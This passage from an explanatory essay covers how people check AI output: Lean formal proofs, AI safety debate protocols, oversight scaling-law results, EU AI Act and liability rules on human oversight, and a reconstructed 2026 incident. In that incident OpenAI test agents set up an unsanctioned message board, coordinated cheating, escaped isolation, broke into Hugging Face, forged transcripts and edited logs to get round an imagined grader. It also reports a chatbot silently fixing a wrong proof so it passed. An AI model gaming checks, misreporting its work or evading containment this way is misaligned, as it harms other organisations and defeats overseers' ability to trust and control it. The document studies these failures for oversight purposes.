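Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether the statement means what they think it means. For example, Lean accepts a proof that 3 − 5 = 0 because it defines subtraction on the natural numbers to stop at zero. A reader who doesn't know this convention will misunderstand the theorem. A statement can also be true for a trivial reason, such as "every even prime above 2 is a perfect square", which is true because there are no such primes.

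Someone also has to check whether a result is new, which a formal proof can't show. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems from a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers that the list's keeper didn't know about.

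A formal proof can leave the written proof unchecked. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written proof in the paper with the formal proof in Lean and found that they contain different arguments.

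In one school-level example, a chatbot was asked to write a wrong proof in Lean. The proof was meant to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but it factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0 the expression is 1, but the wrong factorisation gives −1. The chatbot corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a valid Lean proof, so the theorem passed the check although the original written proof was still wrong. An AI that has to keep revising until Lean accepts the code will tend to do this, because any valid proof counts as success.

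In the Navier–Stokes paper, one estimate requires four extra derivatives (rates of change) of a function, but the closest theorem in the Lean code requires five. The paper and the code also differ in the conclusion and method of another estimate. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't show the written proof to be right, not that the proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does prove the result, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

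Readers who need only the final theorem can rely on the Lean version despite the mismatch, but those who want to reuse the estimate with four derivatives in other work can't. That limitation matters because mathematicians often value a proof more for its methods than for its conclusion.

Formal checking can save a great deal of reading. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 in a 249-page document, each with a formal proof that anyone can recheck using the software Lean. A reader who trusts Lean can skip the arguments and read only the formal statements and the definitions they use. By contrast, OpenAI has withheld a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, while a committee of five physicists checks it. Until the company releases the proof, outsiders can rely only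 on the committee's judgment.

### Experiments and advice

A predicted protein shape comes with no proof to check, but biologists can compare it with the shape found by experiment. In a competition called CASP, programs predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have determined but not yet published. In 2020, people could tell from this comparison, without knowing how DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 worked, that many of its predictions were about as accurate as the experiments.

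This check is too slow and expensive for laboratories to apply to each of the roughly 200 million predictions that DeepMind has since published. For most of them, biologists rely on the program's record and its confidence scores. But a drug company can pay a laboratory to test a particular predicted shape before investing in it.

A government that asks a chatbot whether to raise the retirement age can't test the answer by experiment. The effects take decades, nobody can observe what would have happened under the other choice, and people disagree about what would count as success. An expert can verify the figures in the answer and consider the reasons, but might still miss that a well-written answer is bad. The expert also may not know what the answer leaves out.

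### Debate

When a person cannot tell whether a result is correct, another machine might be able to help. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having two copies of a model answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which copy made the most useful true statements. The debate is zero-sum, and training makes the winning behavior more likely.

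In one example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, try to convince a judge where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska. Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing to add that could change the judge's mind. The judge never hears most of the arguments about Alaska and Bali, but if both sides always choose their best reply, the one line of argument she hears is evidence about the rest.

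The saving is easiest to see in a counting problem. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes between 1 and 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules require her to say how many are in each half. Her numbers have to add up to seven, so at least one of them must be wrong. She says four in the lower half and three in the upper. Bob picks the upper half, from 9 to 16, and she has to divide it again:

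| Range Bob disputes | Alice's count | How she divides it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 16 | 3 | one in 9–12, two in 13–16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | one in 13–14, one in 15–16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not |

Bob now disputes that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, so Alice loses. The judge has done a few additions and examined one number. For numbers up to about a billion, she would need only 30 rounds, because each round halves the range.

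Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, meaning memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. They prove that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer after a debate of polynomial length, provided both debaters play perfectly. Without a debate, such a judge would see only one machine's answer and supporting evidence, and could handle only problems in NP, such as finding a factor. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

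The debate theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge follows an algorithm without mistakes. Irving and colleagues therefore call it an analogy. Whether debate works with real models and human judges depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say people have to test this claim for each use.

### Flaws that neither side can find

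Bob could refute Alice because he knew which half contained her mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes cases where both debaters know that an argument is wrong but neither can say where the mistake is.

If p is an odd prime, then 2^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For p = 15 the remainder of 2^14 is 4, which shows that 15 isn't prime without revealing its factors, 3 and 5. Refined versions of this test work quickly for numbers with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows a quick way to find the factors of such numbers on an ordinary computer. A dishonest Alice can therefore claim that a huge composite number is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges, and state for each range that it contains none. Bob knows from the test that one of these statements is false, but if he has to pick one, he will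 probably pick a true one and lose. This problem came up in early experiments with human debaters.

An earlier approach gave up dividing the argument into parts. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, whereas the original theorem could require an exponential number. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge, which undoes much of this reduction in work.

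In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still divides the problem into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one. He assigns a probability to each claim, and Alice has to point to a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and in the last round a human judgment replaces Bob's estimate.

In the example, Bob assigns each of the ten claims a probability of 90 per cent and says that one is certainly false. If Alice picks a range at random and says that 90 per cent is too low, she gains nothing on average. Nine times out of ten the claim is true and she gains 0.1; otherwise she loses 0.9. She could do better only if she knew where the factor was, in which case she could have told the judge.

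Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't reliably improve on, with effort comparable to hers. But his effort grows roughly eightfold with each claim added to a round, so Alice may make only a few claims at a time. An honest Alice also needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. For example, if two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, a quarter of those positive findings would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. An argument with 100 steps that all have to be right is much less stable. If each step independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the whole argument has only a 37 per cent chance of being right.

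The protocol rejects a correct argument when every way of dividing it is unstable. This is safer than accepting a wrong argument, but it makes the protocol less useful. Long mathematical proofs often depend on every step, so debate may work least well on the kind of argument that Lean handles best. Such proofs are also hard to check. An earlier version of the main theorem, for example, was wrong because of a faulty definition of stability, and three people who then joined the project as authors found and fixed the error.

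### Experiments with weaker judges

In a very simple first test of debate, Irving and colleagues had two programs argue about which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge was a classifier that saw only the pixels the debaters revealed. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

Researchers later tried debates with people. OpenAI used physics questions with surprising answers. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes free-text debates in which debaters could quote evidence and judges could take part. The judges gave probabilities instead of a simple verdict, so a judge confused by a debate could report uncertainty rather than a confident wrong answer. In 2024, two further studies found that interacting with a stronger model can make a judge more accurate.

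These experiments didn't establish what happens as the debaters become much more capable than the judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with four games between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it. They measured ability with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player who is 400 points behind can expect to win about one game in eleven. A model has one rating for its general ability and others for its skill as overseer or opponent in each game. From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating were 400 points higher:

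| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | identify a secret enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | spot a fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | keep a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is far higher than the others partly because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, whereas random play almost never succeeds in the other three games. All four figures fall further as the gap grows, with the figure for debate approaching 50 per cent.

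Some details are more encouraging. On one set of questions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at persuading the judge. A developer might therefore be able to train a specialised judge that keeps up with stronger debaters. In Backdoor Code, the stronger models won more often because more of the faults they inserted worked as intended. They were no better than weaker models at hiding the faults that worked.

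The direction of Engels and colleagues' result is more trustworthy than the exact figures. They used models as judges, so the figures don't measure how well people would do. They also told the models to be deceptive, and a model that had learned deception in training might be better at it. Finally, they projected the success rates from straight lines fitted to their data instead of measuring them directly.

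### Who oversees the overseer

When a gap is too wide for one overseer, developers could bridge it in steps. A trusted weak model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next. Suppose the final system is 500 points more capable than the first overseer, but the game gives every overseer a 200-point advantage. Acting alone, the first overseer is 300 points behind and succeeds 15 per cent of the time. With one model halfway between them, the overseer at each of the two steps is only 50 points behind. Each step then succeeds 43 per cent of the time, and both succeed 18 per cent of the time. With three models in between, each of the four steps succeeds 61 per cent of the time, but all four succeed only 14 per cent of the time.

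Adding a step to a chain of oversight makes each step easier but creates another chance to fail. Engels and colleagues calculate that, in games that strongly favour the overseer, the best number of steps can raise the chance of success from about 5 to 95 per cent, but a chain doesn't help when the game favours the opponent. They assume that the steps are independent, but if a model in the chain has merely learned to look trustworthy, everything it approves becomes doubtful.

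Several overseers who examine the same result may also miss the same errors. If two models each miss 10 per cent of errors independently, only 1 per cent get past both. But if they miss the same ones, perhaps because they learned from the same texts, the second model adds nothing and 10 per cent still get through. Debaters might also cooperate to deceive the judge, a possibility that Engels and colleagues leave out of their experiments.

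Esposito's question therefore also applies to any overseer that is itself a learned model, since people can't follow how it reaches its verdicts either. For Lean, the regress ends after one step, because people wrote the kernel and can read it. In a debate, it ends with a person who judges one small claim, as long as the assumptions hold. But to save people's time, Irving and colleagues also suggest training models to predict the human judge's verdicts, in which case most verdicts would come from another learned model.

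People can test a model that oversees another system in ways that they can't test the system itself. They might plant 100 faults in computer programs and count how many the overseer reports, which is easy because they know where the faults are. If it finds 95, it is useful even though nobody understands how it finds them. But the test covers only faults that people can think of, and a more capable system might make others.

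In software, people could also concentrate on what the machine has to check. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that when people can no longer judge every change to a program, they instead review the decisions and contracts that the changes have to respect. These are short and far fewer than the changes. The article adds that people should keep the authority to make these decisions even if a machine can predict the consequences better.

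People can check a result without following how it was made if someone can write down what they want, much as they can read a theorem and leave its proof to the proof checker Lean. A company can require that its payment program never pay the same invoice twice, and a machine can check every change to the program against that rule. But nobody can write an equally short rule for good advice on retirement policy. If a government uses a second model to evaluate the first model's advice, it gets another opinion that it can't check.

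## People, law and organisations as overseers

Lawmakers often respond to machines that nobody can fully check by requiring a person to supervise them. The European Union's AI Act does this for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that help decide who gets a loan, a job or a place at a school. The supervisor usually understands the system no better than anyone else, so it matters exactly what the law expects of her.

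### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system safely, with a stop button or something similar. If a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

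None of this requires the overseer to know how the system reaches its results. She needs to know its "capacities and limitations", much as Ashby's child knows what the door handle does. For example, a loan officer could know that the bank's model is much less reliable for self-employed applicants, provided someone has checked its results for them separately.

The provider must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that this duty is hard to enforce, and that a rule aimed at providers does too little about the design and working conditions that cause the bias. For example, a software company can put a warning in the manual, but the bank using the software decides how much time its loan officer has for each application.

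These duties don't apply yet. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, these requirements start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

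### What the affected person can demand

Article 86 lets people demand an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision seriously affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken". BEUC, the European consumer organisation, insists in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge the decision.

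The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until December 2027, a bank could therefore argue that its model does not yet count as high-risk, though it is unclear whether a court would agree.

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, may be more useful to the applicant. Its Article 22, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A company can make such decisions if it needs them for a contract or has the person's explicit consent, but the applicant can then state her view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

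In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a bank to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk approve whatever the model recommends. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

In February 2025 the court also clarified what companies have to explain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be an adequate explanation. The customer was entitled to learn, in a form she could understand, which of her data the company had used and how. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

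The refused loan applicant received an explanation of this kind, which didn't mention the deduction for her address. But the court requires the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so the bank would have to reveal that it had used her address. This requirement is stricter than Esposito's standard, which an explanation can meet even if it is based on different information from the decision.

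AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an opinion article arguing that Article 86 may have little practical effect beside the equivalent right in data protection law. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the right. But it does cover decisions that a person makes based on a system's output, which data protection law covers only if the output largely determines the decision.

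### Paying for damage that nobody can explain

An injured person who sues normally has to prove that the defendant's fault caused the damage. Suppose a hospital ignores the instructions for a diagnostic program and gives it blurred scans. The program misses a tumour, and the patient sues. She can prove that the scans were blurred, but to prove that the program would have found the tumour in a sharp scan, she would have to know how it responds to scans.

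In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to deal with this problem, and Esposito cites it in support of her approach. If the patient proved the fault and it was reasonably likely to have influenced the program's output, the court would presume that it had. For systems that weren't high-risk, the court would do this only if it considered the connection excessively difficult to prove. The hospital could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the program also missed the tumour on a sharp scan. The proposal thus placed the burden of opacity on the hospital, which was better placed than the patient to reduce it.

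The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement. Part of the idea survives in the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. The court must presume that a product was defective or caused the damage if the injured person shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would help a patient sue the program's manufacturer but not an applicant who was refused a loan because of her address.

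### Whether people can do the job

Article 14 assumes that a person with the right information can recognise a bad result. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this for models that people can read, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). In a series of experiments, about 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model that used either two or eight facts about each flat. Some participants could see how much each fact counted, while others saw only the predicted price.

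People who could see inside the two-fact model were better at predicting the price it would give a new flat, but no better at deciding when to follow it. Seeing inside the model even made people worse at correcting its large mistakes, such as the price it gave a small flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted them from the flat's odd features. The participants weren't property experts, who might have noticed the bathrooms anyway. Still, a bank that shows its loan officers every weight in its model can't assume that they will catch more of the model's errors.

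*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and both together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. If the better one averaged 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, the combination would average about 67.7. The combination usually did better than people alone, so adding AI to human work improved performance more than adding people to an AI system's work.

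When people alone outperformed the AI, combining the two tended to improve the results further, but when the AI alone was better, adding a person tended to worsen them. Suppose a model decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 50 wrong. An officer reverses 60 of its decisions, correcting 20 mistakes and introducing 40 new ones, which leaves 70 mistakes instead of 50. More than half of her reversals have to be right for her to improve on the model's results, though she doesn't need to be right more often than the model is overall.

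These experiments measured average performance, but an overseer who adds a few small mistakes every week may still be worth having if she prevents one catastrophe in ten years. Few experiments are long enough to include such a rare case, and someone who has seen the machine get thousands of cases right may not be paying attention when it makes a serious mistake.

Training people about automation bias doesn't eliminate it. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all taken a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in some cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, against about 85 per cent for the others. The trial was small, but its participants had more preparation than most people who will have to supervise such systems.

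Overseers may also lose the skills they need to check a machine's work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous polyp in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the drop. If AI did cause it, hospitals can't count on doctors to catch the machine's errors indefinitely, because doctors who use AI get less practice at finding polyps themselves.

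### Oversight as an alibi

Ben Green thinks oversight rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they generally rely on abilities people don't have. He also argues that such policies make doubtful algorithms look acceptable. If an agency can use an algorithm as long as an official reviews its results, nobody has to ask whether the algorithm is good enough to use.

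The official is also available to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, but the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

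Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that using one is appropriate and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review its case.

Defenders of Article 14 can reply that the Act doesn't allow an overseer to substitute for a sound system. High-risk systems must also meet requirements for accuracy and data quality, and Article 14 is meant especially for the risks that remain. This answers Green as far as the text of the law goes, but a provider will still be tempted to leave a difficult risk to the overseer, because adding a warning to the manual costs less than fixing the model.

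Authorities could also test whether overseers are effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. On a checklist, the loan officer's 60 reversals would look like proof of vigilance, but an experiment using applications with known correct outcomes would show that she was making the results worse.

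Green's evidence doesn't address one reason for involving humans. Someone who objects to a decision needs a person with the authority to change it, as Höntsch's critique of Esposito implies. That person doesn't have to be good at spotting the machine's errors on her own, because the applicant will point them out. This supports having an appeals process, but gives little support to having an official check every result.

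### The intrusion at Hugging Face

An organisation can do more than a single official because it has more staff and keeps records. But the person who notices something may not be the one who can act on it, as happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI was testing how well agents could exploit security flaws in software. Agents are language models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a command line. Tens of thousands of them were supposed to work on the test, called ExploitGym, in isolation from one another and from the internet. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents began exchanging messages through a shared internal software store, mostly about ways to cheat. About 700 of them later took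 part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of this long before. The dates in the following table come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August:

| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| about 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
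| 27 June | After an alert, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to agents in the test and found a message board; staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the software store; OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shut the intruders out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly |
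| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacted Hugging Face to find out whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert revealed unusual activity by agents inside OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and realised that its agents were probably the attackers |
| 21 July | OpenAI informed the public |

OpenAI asked Hugging Face, the victim, about the attack three days before it suspected its own agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that Hugging Face had already replaced some of the stolen credentials when OpenAI reported them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

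This delay had little to do with the agents being hard to understand. They reasoned in English, and one wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the others. Responders knew about a message board on 27 June. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for such incidents still didn't recognise its existence or importance on 5 and 6 July. They repaired the flaw that the agents had exploited and emptied the software store, which deleted the old messages. On 8 July, a day after testing resumed, agents set up a new board.

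In Wiener's terms, OpenAI had a brake and used it in early July, but the people who could have used it again didn't know they needed to.

### Reconstructing what the agents did

OpenAI invited two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises between late July and mid-August. They mainly used more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and chain of thought.

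At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out what was missing, they drew random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Most of those agents weren't in the collection, and a larger check by OpenAI indicated that it covered only about 30 per cent of the agents' activity. OpenAI then supplied a nearly complete set, and the investigators could trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them. This check required two records produced separately, but no knowledge of the models.

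The larger set also showed that some of the records were false. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had run one command and made it look like another, or had falsified the result. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out better forgeries that they had missed.

If each transcript had three million tokens, a person reading 300 tokens a minute would have needed more than 120 years of working days to read them all. The investigators therefore left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and spent an estimated $400,000 worth of computing credits on it. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on the same model.

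The model's work was often poor. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear. METR found no case of the model lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one.

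The investigation corrected the first account of the agents' motives. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. The chains of thought that METR examined suggested that their main aim was to learn how the test was scored. The agents could already produce the codes that counted as correct answers, but they assumed in their reasoning that a second program would read the transcripts and reject any code obtained by cheating. OpenAI had no such program, so the agents could have handed in the codes and received full marks. Much of their effort, including the break-in, went into getting around this imagined overseer.

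This is a reconstruction of events and of the reasons the agents wrote down, and those reasons may not reflect what produced their behaviour. The investigators didn't examine the models' parameters. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, an internal research model, after the incident, so the investigators couldn't question it, and nobody could repeat a run with one message removed to see whether the agent still joined the attack.

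METR doesn't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Its agreement with OpenAI ruled out investigating how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also ruled out assessing the company's safeguards or response. The investigation covered events only up to 13 July, but the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems continued after that.

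OpenAI could also redact confidential information from the report. METR accepted no payment apart from the computing credits, and it says that nothing important was redacted without a notice. But it admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its decisions about the text. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive. He wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States, and suggested that the law should compel companies to grant this after serious incidents. Aviation has shown that this is workable, and a company that chooses the questions will probably avoid the most embarrassing ones.

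### Stopping, limiting and recording

OpenAI could stop the agents without knowing why they had behaved as they did. It ended the tests that were running on 20 July and blocked ExploitGym entirely. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down everything that used the main model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it. But overseers can stop a system completely only if they know about every copy, and on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down another version from the same family that was still running.

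The harder decision came on 27 June, when the staff on call had to judge whether strange behaviour was dangerous. A rule made in advance, such as stopping a test whenever agents communicate in a way nobody planned, could have spared them this judgment. Most such stops would probably be unnecessary. But a company that interrupts a test loses some computing time, whereas the harm from continuing this one fell partly on another company.

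Limits on access work even if nobody notices a problem. After the incident, OpenAI cut off all outgoing connections from the research environment where the agents had run, then allowed them again case by case. It had provided the shared software store because agents need software to do their tasks, so this protection made them less useful, as with Ashby's tortoise.

Such limits are more dependable than good behaviour. OpenAI found in a later experiment that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. But if one agent in ten attacked without these measures, a hundredfold reduction would still leave one in a thousand, or 50 among 50,000 agents. If the agents share a message board, one that finds a way through can pass it on to all the others.

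Records also need protection from the AI agents. Agents edited the logs they could reach inside their own environments, but OpenAI kept the transcripts elsewhere, and METR saw no sign that any agent had altered them. The copy of the message board is less certain to be accurate because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control of the software store to change old messages, although METR considers significant changes unlikely. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have outsiders investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation.

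The AI Act's rules on human oversight would probably not have helped. They cover high-risk systems in use, and the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The main model was an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and it caused the damage before it could have become a product.

### Arguing that a system is safe

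Other industries assess safety before release using a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The regulator asks each operator to show why its own platform is safe, rather than checking the operator against a fixed list of rules. Green wants something similar from government agencies.

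A safety case for a learned model doesn't have to explain how the model works. A safety case for OpenAI's test could have rested on two claims, that the agents couldn't reach the internet and that they couldn't communicate with one another. The evidence would have been descriptions of the barriers and the results of attempts to break through them. If both claims were true, the agents could have done little harm outside the test, whatever they were capable of.

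Writing the claims down also makes it clear which observations contradict them. The message board that responders found on 27 June disproved the second claim. With a safety case, the staff on call would have had to ask whether the argument for running the test still held, and it plainly didn't. In early July, OpenAI closed the route that the agents had used, but to restore the claim it would have had to show that no similar route remained.

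A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had completed a safety case for it about a year earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger. The people who prepared the actual one had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years.
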